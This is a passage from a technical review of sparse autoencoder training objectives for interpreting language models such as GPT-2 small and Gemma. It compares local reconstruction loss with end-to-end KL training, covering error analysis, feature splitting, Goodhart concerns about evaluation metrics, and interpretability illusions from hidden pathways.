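Deshpande proves a related result about the information a reconstruction preserves. Researchers often test for information in an activation by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries that predicts some property of the text. Deshpande's probes use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights with strength λ. Deshpande shows that for every positive λ, there are two reconstructions of the same data with the same squared error, L0 and average damage to probes, where each is better than the other for some probe.

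The proof is a small construction. With the numbers that Deshpande uses to illustrate it, the original data and the two reconstructions are

```
X = | 1  0 |      X̂₁ = | 1.5  0 |      X̂₂ = | 1  0   |
    | 0  1 |           | 0    1 |           | 0  1.5 |
```

Each row is a token and each column a coordinate. Both reconstructions use one feature per token and have a squared error of 0.25. At λ = 0.5, a probe trained to output 1 on the top token and 0 on the other outputs 0.50 on the top token when fitted to the original data. Refitting it to X̂₂ leaves this value at 0.50, but refitting it to X̂₁ raises it to 0.69. For a probe that picks out the bottom token, only X̂₁ leaves the result unchanged.

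The proposition applies to probes that the researcher refits to each reconstruction. A language model's later layers are fixed, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, but the expansion above leads to the same conclusion. An error of length 1 causes a divergence of 0.01 along direction A and 1.0 along direction B.

To test whether training could exploit this freedom, Deshpande combined the squared error with a term that penalizes differences between the predictions of probes fitted to x and to x̂. The squared error is still needed because refitted probes would make the same predictions from a rotated copy of the activations, but the model's later layers could not use that copy. Deshpande chose the new term's weight in short runs, then trained three pairs of SAEs at block 8 of GPT-2 small, each SAE on 100 million tokens. The SAEs in each pair differed only in whether their loss included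 the new term.

The extra term reduced probe distortion on held-out text by 10.6% to 11.4%. Reconstruction error also fell slightly, by 0.06% to 0.31%. The new SAE was clearly better for 67% to 69% of randomly chosen prediction targets and clearly worse for 9% to 10%. Standard training had therefore found one of several reconstructions with about equal error, but not the best one for most probes.

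The new SAEs had mixed effects on the model's own behavior. On ordinary web text, splicing them into GPT-2 gave a KL divergence 1.0% to 2.6% lower than splicing in the SAEs they were paired with. But in all three pairs, their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that appeared only once. A single pair of SAEs for the model Pythia-160M also showed no gain when probes could use only a few features. These results come mostly from one layer of one small model, but they show that SAEs with nearly identical reconstruction error can differ in ways that matter for particular uses.

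### Real errors and random ones

The expansion shows that an error's direction can matter. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested how much it matters in real models by adding random perturbations to GPT-2's activations. The length of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the resulting change in cross-entropy loss. Depending on their direction, perturbations could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude.

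The gradient of the loss predicted the change in loss much better. Its dot product with the perturbation gives a first-order estimate of the change, which correlated well with the actual change, especially at later layers and for small perturbations. If the next token is sampled from the model's own predictions, the average of the squared estimate equals eᵀFe.

Olmo and colleagues conclude that standard training tends to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output, such as direction B in the example. Their gradient SAE keeps the squared error as its loss, but its TopK step chooses features based on both their activation and that activation times their estimated effect on the model's loss. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. At an L0 of 32, 34% of their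 features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. One drawback is that the gradient used to estimate a feature's effect depends on the token that came next, so the choice of features uses information that was not available when the model computed the activation.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions several times as much as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because training seemed to produce errors that were unusually harmful for their size.

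Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison, because Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This matters because, according to the expansion, a random error of length 1 in n dimensions has an average effect of half the mean of the n sensitivities. If 10 of GPT-2's 768 directions had a sensitivity of 2 and the rest had none, a random error of length 1 would have an average effect of 0.013 nats, while an error of the same length confined to those 10 directions would have an effect of 1 nat.

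Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other texts. When these errors were the same length as the SAE's, both kinds generally did about as much damage. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but gaps remained at other layers, which Lee and Heimersheim did not explain.

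This explains much of the puzzle, but the errors still do harm. An SAE error does about as much damage as a shift of the same length in the directions along which real activations vary, which is what one would expect if the error contained information the model uses.

As Lee and Heimersheim lengthened an error in these experiments, the KL divergence typically stayed on a low plateau at first and then rose roughly linearly. For scale, the average distance between two real activations at this layer was about 82. A quadratic formula fitted at the original activation describes the plateau but may badly underestimate the effect of an error that goes beyond it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found similar plateaus around SAE reconstructions, so reconstructions mostly behave like real activations in this respect. However, the model responded slightly less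 to a shift toward a reconstruction than to a shift toward the activation being reconstructed, which suggests that the reconstruction loses some information.

### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error vector, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation, then tested it on held-out tokens. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation generally explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

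An SAE that omits a whole direction produces this kind of linear error. In the example with directions A and B, a locally trained SAE leaves out B, so its error is the B part of the activation. Engels and colleagues interpret the predictable part of the error as a sign that SAEs largely fail to learn some subspaces. The predictable share shrinks as dictionaries grow, as expected if larger SAEs learn some of the missing features.

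The remaining nonlinear error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew in the middle layers of both Gemma models, provided L0 was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. A better method of choosing feature activations for the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

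Some of the error that persists in larger SAEs may come from curvature. An SAE adds up straight directions, so it can only approximate activations that lie on a curved surface. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces. A surface's dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. They also analyzed 844 SAEs from all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations was a better predictor than the layer's depth of how much its SAEs gained from a larger dictionary. If curvature is the cause, a different loss could change which errors remain but could not remove them all.

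The local objective measures the size of the error, so it matters whether size predicts harm to the model. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error and measuring how much of the increase in cross-entropy each reversed. Each part reversed about as much as its size would suggest, the linear part perhaps slightly more. This is evidence in favor of squared error, which was a fair guide to damage here. The result is compatible with the large differences between directions that Olmo and colleagues found, since each part of the error mixes many directions and their sensitivities may average out.

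Other evidence suggests that the errors carry specific information. Marks and colleagues, cited by Braun and colleagues, traced how certain features influence a model's performance and found that a significant part of the influence passed through the reconstruction errors. An analysis of the SAE's features alone would miss that part of the computation.

Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to how features act together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on copying, subject–verb agreement and IOI. It tested how well the effects of features predict the change in the model's behavior when several features are combined. Two measures of how badly these predictions failed were almost uncorrelated with the variance that the SAE left unexplained on a prompt (coefficients between −0.11 and 0.03). A score based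 on the features' effects correlated more strongly with the failures (0.20 to 0.43).

### Shrinkage

Some of the error comes from the sparsity penalty. An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks every clearly active feature by the same amount, λ/2, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. At λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 10 falls to 9.8, one of strength 1 falls to 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 falls to zero. The reconstruction therefore has too small a norm and overrepresents the strongest features, which adds to the error on influential features with small activations.

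The effect of a reconstruction whose only error is that it is too short is harder to judge. Normalisation corrects the length of the next block's input, but that block then adds an output of normal size to a residual stream that is too small. The block's output therefore makes up too large a share of what later layers receive.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs usually don't use an L1 penalty. Gated SAEs keep it but apply it only to the part of the encoder that determines which features are active, while a separate part estimates their strength. Engels and colleagues still found that the JumpReLU SAEs in *Gemma Scope* gave reconstructions about 10% shorter than the original activations.

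A reconstruction can also be too short because it is incomplete. If rescaling the reconstructions cannot lower the squared error any further, the average squared lengths of the reconstruction and the error add up to that of the original. An SAE that misses 19% of the squared length will therefore give reconstructions about 10% too short, even without any penalty on activation strength. Engels and colleagues found that this shortening does not fully explain the linear part of the error. Shortening alone would make that part point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

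### The case for matching everything

Using an output loss requires deciding which outputs matter, and on what text. Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the network's behavior on the training distribution. This definition suits someone who wants to explain that behavior, but it leaves out features that the model computes and does not use there. For example, a model might represent that a passage is ironic in texts where irony rarely changes the next word. An output loss would barely penalize an SAE for dropping this feature, even if it affected the model's answers to a question about the author's tone. Local training keeps such a feature if it accounts for enough of the variance in the activations, without anyone having to decide in advance whether it is important.

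If the reconstruction x̂ equals the original activation x, every later layer computes what it did before, and any measurement of x gives the same result on x̂. Exactly matching one set of outputs does not guarantee this. With a limited number of features, though, no SAE reconstructs activations exactly, and which information it keeps depends on the loss.

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so a local loss gives large activations more weight than small ones. Ignoring normalisation, we could multiply direction B in the example by 4 and divide the weights that read from it by 4 without changing the function the model computes. B's variance would rise from 1 to 16, more than A's 9, so local training would now give its one feature to B. B's sensitivity would fall from 2 to 0.125, and the KL divergence caused by leaving B out would still be 1.0.

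Local training also doesn't protect rare features. If the SAE omits a feature that has a strength of 10 on one token in 100,000, the average squared error rises by only 0.001. Omitting a feature that varies by 0.1 around its average on every token adds 0.01, ten times as much. The argument for local training works best for features that are strong and common in the training text but seldom affect the next token there. For features that are weak but influential, the expansion and the experiments of Olmo and colleagues support using a loss that accounts for the output.

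## The end-to-end objective and what it gains

Computing an SAE's loss from the model's output is the most direct way to make the loss account for that output. Braun and colleagues did this to find functionally important features, meaning those that help explain the network's behavior on the training distribution.

Larger SAE dictionaries often divide one feature into several more specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. Braun and colleagues argue that an SAE trained on squared error may therefore waste much of its limited dictionary on distinctions that barely affect the model's predictions. A new objective would hardly be needed if the model's activations used only a small, fixed set of features, because an SAE trained on squared error would find the whole set.

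### One training step

Each step of end-to-end training uses a batch of text sequences:

```
1. run the original model       →  activations x, output distribution p
2. encode                          f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
3. decode                          x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
4. put x̂ in place of x and
   run the later layers         →  output distribution q
5. compute the loss                KL(q, p) + (λ/n) · ‖f‖₁
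6. backpropagate through the later layers, but update only the SAE
```

Here n is the length of the activation vector and λ controls sparsity. Backpropagation through the later layers computes how the output depends on x̂, but the optimizer updates only the SAE, and the model's own weights stay frozen. The encoder takes the original activation x as input, but the loss has no term comparing x with x̂.

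Local training pushes x̂ directly toward x, whereas the end-to-end gradient starts at the logits. For KL(p‖q), the gradient at the logits is q − p, which is positive for tokens to which the spliced model gives too much probability and negative for tokens to which it gives too little. Backpropagation then multiplies this vector by the transposed Jacobian of the later layers to get the gradient at x̂.

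In the earlier example with directions A and B, suppose the reconstruction is off by 3 along A and by 1 along B. The local gradient is 6 along A and 2 along B. The second-order approximation gives an end-to-end gradient of 0.06 along A and 2 along B, so almost all of the correction is along B, the direction that affects the output. If q equals p, the gradient of the KL term is zero no matter how far x̂ is from x.

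An earlier method also trained on the output, but it changed the model too. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced each activation with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, or codebook, choosing those closest in direction to the activation. They trained the codebooks and the model together on next-token prediction, with an added reconstruction term. With codebooks on every attention head, a 24-layer model predicted about 46% of tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 50.5% for an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text. When they froze the model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%.

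With the model frozen, codebooks trained only on reconstruction reached 28% on the same text, slightly worse than those trained on prediction. In a one-layer model of children's stories, reconstruction did better, with 52% against 47% for prediction. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune these runs thoroughly, so they are weak evidence about which objective is better. Codebooks also restrict the model much more than an SAE does. Each attention head could use only eight vectors at a time, all at fixed strength, and this applied in every layer at once. Braun and colleagues inserted one SAE at a time, which made it practical to leave the model unchanged. Their SAEs therefore describe the original model, whereas a codebook describes a model that training has changed to work with it.

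### The results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 features and was trained on 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 410 million tokens of web text. They compared local training, end-to-end training, and a variant of end-to-end training that adds a reconstruction loss on the activations of later layers. For each type they varied the sparsity penalty to compare SAEs with a similar L0 or a similar effect on the model's loss. They had chosen the general design to get the best results from local SAEs, so the comparison, if anything, favors local training.

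In each pair below, the local SAE comes first and the end-to-end SAE second. Living features are those that are not dead.

| Layer | Matched on | L0 | Cross-entropy increase (nats) | Living features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Loss | 73.5 / 33.4 | 0.016 / 0.020 | 41,000 / 22,000 |
| 6 | Loss | 69.4 / 27.5 | 0.145 / 0.144 | 26,000 / 22,000 |
| 10 | Loss | 162.7 / 62.3 | 0.122 / 0.131 | 33,000 / 25,000 |
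| 2 | L0 | 18.4 / 18.6 | 0.101 / 0.043 | 18,000 / 20,000 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 / 39.7 | 0.228 / 0.099 | 21,000 / 25,000 |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9 / 62.3 | 0.202 / 0.131 | 28,000 / 25,000 |

At layer 6, the local SAE needed 2.5 times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the model's predictions equally well. With about 40 active features each, the local SAE lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 20%, while the end-to-end SAE lowered it by 9%. With 50 to 300 active features at this layer, the end-to-end SAEs increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAEs did.

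The matches are only approximate. At layer 2, the end-to-end SAE in the loss-matched pair caused a loss increase a quarter larger than the local one did, so the difference in L0 somewhat overstates its advantage. At layer 10, the end-to-end SAE in the L0-matched pair caused a smaller loss increase despite using fewer features. The variant with a downstream loss did almost as well as pure end-to-end training, with an L0 of 36.8 and a loss increase of 0.125 nats at layer 6. Braun and colleagues also found a clear advantage for end-to-end training in a million-parameter model trained on short stories.

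### Whether more compute would close the gap

End-to-end training is slower, so a fair comparison should ask what local training could do with the extra time. On a single GPU, the runs took:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 1.9 |

Local training takes longer at deeper layers because the model has to run further to produce the activations. End-to-end training always runs the whole model, but at deeper layers it has fewer layers to backpropagate through. The variant with a downstream loss took about the same time as pure end-to-end training.

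Braun and colleagues trained the local SAE at layer 6 with either a larger dictionary (76,800 features) or twice as much text. Neither change noticeably improved its trade-off between L0 and loss. Doubling the text would bring its training time to about nine and a half hours, almost as long as the end-to-end run. The local SAE had also nearly stopped improving by 200,000 sequences, so lack of compute doesn't explain its worse results.

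The check does not show whether a better local method would have closed the gap. All of these SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, so some of the gain from end-to-end training may come from making up for shrinkage, which newer local methods reduce.

The ratio of 2 to 3.5 also understates the extra compute for anyone who wants many SAEs. Karvonen considers a researcher training six of them at a model's middle layer. End-to-end training runs the original and spliced models and backpropagates, which takes about four times as much compute as a single forward pass. Local training can stop the forward pass at the middle layer, which halves its compute, and reuse the activations for all six SAEs, which reduces it by another factor of six. The language-model part of end-to-end training can therefore take up to 48 times as much compute. The total rises by less, because training the SAEs themselves also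 takes compute.

Braun and colleagues suggest saving some of the training time by starting from a locally trained SAE, using less text or a smaller dictionary, or training SAEs at several layers at once.

### Smaller dictionaries and less splitting

A smaller dictionary gives researchers fewer features to examine. At the same loss, the end-to-end SAEs had fewer living features than the local SAEs at every layer, with the largest difference at layer 2. At the same L0, however, they had more living features at layers 2 and 6.

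The number of living features also depends on the learning rate. Raising the rate reduced the number for all three types of SAE. Up to a point, it had little effect on the trade-off between L0 and loss. Braun and colleagues did not use the higher rates in their main runs because L0 tended to creep up during training at those rates.

Adding the downstream loss at layer 6 further reduced the number of living features, to 15,000. This is odd, because that loss gives the SAE more to match. A reader of Apollo Research's summary of the work on the Alignment Forum asked about this result and suggested that KL divergence alone may be harder to optimize and that matching the later activations could guide the training.

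Braun and colleagues measured feature splitting by each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary, since split features tend to point in similar directions. At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end one, but only 0.04 higher than in the variant with a downstream loss. The local SAE's larger dictionary did not explain these differences.

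The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the reduction in feature splitting. Pure end-to-end training gives almost no gradient along directions that the later layers don't use, so two features can differ there more or less at random. These differences, which the downstream loss limits, would make the features look less alike without making their effects on the model more distinct.

Braun and colleagues also compared groups of related features in the local and downstream SAEs at layer 6. One group responded to words such as "by". The local SAE had separate features for "led by", "stop by", "directed by" and "killed by", while each downstream feature covered a broad range of contexts. Another group predicted words that open a new sentence or paragraph, such as "Moreover" and "Finally", and contained 67 local features but only three downstream ones. A neighboring group with a similar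 role had eight local features and 19 downstream ones, which makes the overall contrast less stark.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. The downstream variant had 48 features in a group that mostly marked the start of a new document, while the local SAE had two. This could be because the start of a document greatly affects what the model predicts next. If so, training on the output removes some fine distinctions and moves others to places where they matter for prediction.

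### A direction that training on the output drops

At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a real case of an SAE leaving out a direction that has little effect on the output. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first component almost exactly matched the direction of the unusually large activations that GPT-2 produces at the first position of every sequence. Activations at the tokens that separate documents also have moderately large values along this direction.

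The local SAE reproduced this component accurately at every position. The SAE with a downstream loss reproduced it at the first position, where the correlation between original and reconstructed values was 0.996, but at other positions the correlation was only 0.262. To test whether the lost values mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced this component at every position after the first with its value from another text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the next 29 components.

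The local SAE used part of its capacity to keep the direction. A cluster of 593 features, nearly 2% of its living features, had nothing obvious in common except that they pointed partly away from this direction, while the other SAE had only two features in the same region. An objective that ignores the direction leaves this capacity free for other features.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the SAE is for. Someone studying how GPT-2 represents document boundaries might want an SAE that preserves the direction, even if the model makes little use of it at this depth.

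### Interpretability

An SAE that preserved the output with fewer features would be less useful if nobody could tell what the features meant. Braun and colleagues tested this automatically on about 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 20 strongly activating texts, and the score measured how accurate the predictions were.

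This test compared local SAEs only with the variant that has a downstream loss, so it says nothing directly about pure end-to-end training. Positive differences favor the variant:

| Layer | Matched on | Difference in mean score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| 6 | L0 | −0.01 | 0.71 |
| 10 | L0 | +0.03 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Loss | +0.08 | 0.0057 |
| 6 | Loss | +0.10 | 0.00044 |
| 10 | Loss | +0.02 | 0.41 |

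The paper's main text gives slightly different p-values for the two significant results, 0.0053 and 0.0005. Both results would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

When the two SAEs preserved the predictions equally well, the variant's features were clearly easier to explain only at layers 2 and 6. In those comparisons the variant also had about half the L0. The advantage disappeared when the two SAEs had equal L0, so it probably came from greater sparsity. The test used only texts that strongly activate a feature, so a feature could score well even if its weaker activations made no sense.

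### The Goodhart objection

Researchers had long used the increase in cross-entropy to check SAEs trained on other objectives. A local SAE's loss does not depend on the model's output, so a small increase in cross-entropy was independent evidence that its features captured information the model uses. End-to-end training optimizes a closely related measure. Braun and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

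Proponents of end-to-end training reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. They therefore consider it good to directly optimize measures of explained performance, such as KL divergence, the increase in cross-entropy and the reconstruction error at later layers.

The reply is persuasive about the output. The end-to-end SAEs preserved GPT-2's predictions better on text outside their training sample, which is useful to anyone who needs a sparse replacement with the same outputs. Researchers had also been choosing between SAE designs by their scores on this measure, so it was already a target of sorts. Local training has a similar problem, since a low squared error is weak evidence for an SAE's features when the SAE was trained to minimize that error.

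But the reply holds only if an SAE that reproduces more of the performance also explains more of it. Braun and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. Their pure end-to-end SAEs produced later-layer activations quite different from the original model's and learned different features from one random seed to the next, which is why they also trained the variant with a downstream loss. A good test of the objection should therefore use measures that neither objective optimizes.

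The paper contains one such test, on subject–verb agreement. GPT-2 had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Braun and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect forms, on a scale where 100% means the splice left the average gap unchanged. They tested four kinds of sentence at three layers and found no clear pattern.

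At equal L0, end-to-end training did somewhat better than that verdict suggests. Averaged over the 12 combinations of layer and sentence type, the local SAEs were 8.5 percentage points away from 100% and the pure end-to-end SAEs were 3.6 away. For SAEs with a similar increase in loss, the averages were 6.7 and 4.6, but the end-to-end SAE was closer to 100% in only six of the 12 cases. This is weak evidence, since each comparison used one SAE of each type per layer, but it suggests that the better next-token predictions from end-to-end training carry over to this task, with no clear benefit beyond that.

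Karvonen compared training methods on *SAEBench* and found that SAEs trained end to end scored notably lower on several measures than other SAEs with a similar cross-entropy. One of these measures, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering related facts, such as the language its people speak. Another tests whether removing the features for one concept damages a classifier for that concept but not classifiers for other concepts.

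Karvonen suspects that the lack of shuffling may have lowered some scores. That doesn't obviously explain the gap, because the local SAEs in this comparison saw the text in the same order. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features could be more faithful to the model's computations but harder to separate into human concepts. The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation, but also with the features being worse.

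The objection is therefore right about the evidence. A lower increase in cross-entropy does show that an end-to-end SAE is a better substitute at that layer, but it is no longer independent evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

### Larger models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and Braun and colleagues call for tests on other models and on activations outside the residual stream. Karvonen extended full end-to-end training to Pythia-160M and to Gemma-2-2B, which is about 20 times as large as GPT-2 small. Karvonen used a slightly different loss, which combined the KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer, and trained SAEs with TopK instead of an L1 penalty.

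On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen trained SAEs with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active features per token. With 160, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better. This makes sense if the objectives conflict mainly when few features are active, and Karvonen likewise suggests that squared error may be sufficient when many are. In GPT-2 small, however, end-to-end training kept a large advantage even at higher L0 values. The better local baseline may account for part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and losses, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

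Other work has used the objective more sparingly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the output's KL divergence to compare with their own method, but the model had only four layers and 67 million parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on squared error for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned a few of the SAEs end to end, but did not report separately how much this helped.

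## Reaching the same output by a different route

Apart from the Goodhart objection, training on the output may produce a spliced model that makes the right predictions through a computation the original model does not use on the same text. Freezing the later layers doesn't prevent this. It fixes how they respond to a given activation, but the SAE still determines which activations they receive, and some of those may never occur in the original model.

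### A toy case

Suppose two numbers, x1 and x2, enter the later layers, which compute

```
hidden layer:  h = (ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2))
output:        y = h1 + 2·h2
```

In the data x2 is always 0, so the second hidden unit is never active. Now let a reconstruction replace the activation (2, 0) with (0, 1):

| | Original | Spliced |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Hidden layer | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
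| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Output after lowering x1 by 1 | 1 | 2 |

The outputs match, so a loss on the output is zero, but the squared error at the hidden layer is (2 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 5. The two models also respond differently when x1 falls, because in the spliced model the output no longer comes from x1. Raising x1 by 1 would add 1 to both outputs, so an experiment that only raised x1 would not reveal the difference.

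An SAE can make this substitution on every input. For example, an SAE with a single feature, whose activation is ReLU(x1/2) and whose decoder direction is (0, 1), gives the output 2 · ReLU(x1/2), which always equals the original output, ReLU(x1). A more faithful SAE would have activation ReLU(x1) and direction (1, 0). Both have the same L0 and no output error, but the L1 penalty is half as large for the unfaithful one. End-to-end training with an L1 penalty therefore favors the unfaithful SAE here. More generally, the penalty favors directions that the later layers amplify, whether or not the original model uses them.

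The unfaithful SAE still has a good encoder. Its feature is active exactly when x1 is positive, so a researcher who read the texts that activate it would correctly describe what x1 represents. But the decoder direction would mislead a researcher who traced the feature forward into concluding that the model relies on the second hidden unit. Adding this direction to the original activation would give (2, 1) and raise the output to 4 through an otherwise inactive unit.

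### Similar effects in trained networks

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hidden pathway" as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural data but affects behavior when an intervention activates it. Such a pathway can matter even when the output looks right. In a small ReLU network constructed as an example, an intervention activated a normally silent unit, and the network still chose the expected class as long as a number representing the context stayed below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it chose an unrelated class, which the context alone would not have produced. A spliced model that matches the original on its training text could fail on other text in the same way.

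Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reported a case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in a frozen model's activations from the output alone. Copying an activation's component along this direction from one prompt to another should change the output as if one property of the prompt had changed. Here the property was the order of the two names in the IOI task, and a successful copy would reduce the model's preference for the correct name. In the MLP at layer 8, they found:

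| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| All the MLP's neuron activations | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part of it that cannot | 0% |

Copying one direction had a large effect, although copying everything slightly strengthened the original preference. Makelov and colleagues explain this by splitting the direction into two parts. The first varies with the order of the names but doesn't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but normally varies little. Copying along their sum uses the variation in the first part to change the second, much as the toy SAE reads x1 and writes to x2.

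This interpretation is disputed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if copying the rest has an opposite effect, which would have to be about 55% in this example. Makelov and colleagues had considered that two parts of an MLP might normally cancel out, but thought this unlikely in as many layers as their results would require.

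Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects. KL divergence similarly trains end-to-end SAEs to match the original output, so it doesn't reward exaggerated effects. However, the toy SAE matches that output exactly and still uses the wrong route. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where Braun and colleagues placed their SAEs, less prone to the illusion than MLP neurons.

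Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found a related effect in image classifiers. They connected the first part of one frozen network to the later part of another through a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Maps trained only on the classification loss mostly produced activations that a detector could distinguish from the receiving network's normal ones. This sometimes happened even when they connected a layer to itself and started training from a map that changed nothing. Training the map directly to match the receiving network's activations avoided the problem whenever a good match was possible.

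The classification loss rewards higher accuracy than the original network's, so even a map that copies the activations exactly can be improved on. KL divergence from the original output avoids this problem because an exact copy already minimizes it. But an SAE with few active features can't copy the activations exactly, so training still selects among imperfect reconstructions, and the output loss doesn't penalize them for being unlike the network's normal activations.

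### Signs of a different route in GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with similar increases in loss. The pure end-to-end SAE at layer 6 moved activations at every later layer much further from the original model's than the local SAE did. The result was the same for SAEs at layers 2 and 10. The local SAE had 2.5 times as many active features, which should help it reconstruct activations. But the variant with a downstream loss had nearly as few active features as the pure end-to-end SAE and matched the later activations almost as well as the local one, so sparsity explains little of the gap.

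Some of the error is only a difference in length. The table gives the average length of the reconstruction divided by that of the original activation, leaving out the first position in each text:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

A reconstruction with a small norm reduces the L1 penalty and, because of normalisation, does little harm to the output. At layer 10, though, a block output of normal size would then be more than six times as large relative to the residual stream as in the original model. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained much more of the variance, but the three types of SAE ranked in broadly the same order.

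Even the remaining error doesn't prove that the later layers compute anything differently. The residual stream is a running sum, so an error in a direction that no later block reads stays in the stream and is counted again at every layer. Grant and colleagues consider such differences harmless to many claims about a network.

Braun and colleagues also trained each type of SAE with two random seeds. The local SAEs and the variants with a downstream loss each learned similar features with both seeds, while the pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features with each seed. The end-to-end features also had low average similarity to the local features, and one group of them resembled no local feature. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of features can produce the same output by different paths.

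The features clearly differ, but it is less clear that the paths do. Locally trained SAEs can vary a lot between seeds too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Braun and colleagues used, were more stable. The stability of Braun and colleagues' local SAEs may therefore be partly due to the architecture, but all three of their SAE types shared that architecture, so the contrast between the types must come from the loss.

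Different features can also describe the same information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 local TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The features that almost never reappeared still spanned much the same subspace from seed to seed, as if each SAE used different axes for it. Removing these unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

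End-to-end training adds another source of variation between seeds. Suppose two seeds each learn a feature of length 1, with the same component of length 0.6 in the directions that later layers use and a random component of length 0.8 in directions that don't affect those layers. The cosine similarity of the two features will be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match, although they have exactly the same effect on the model.

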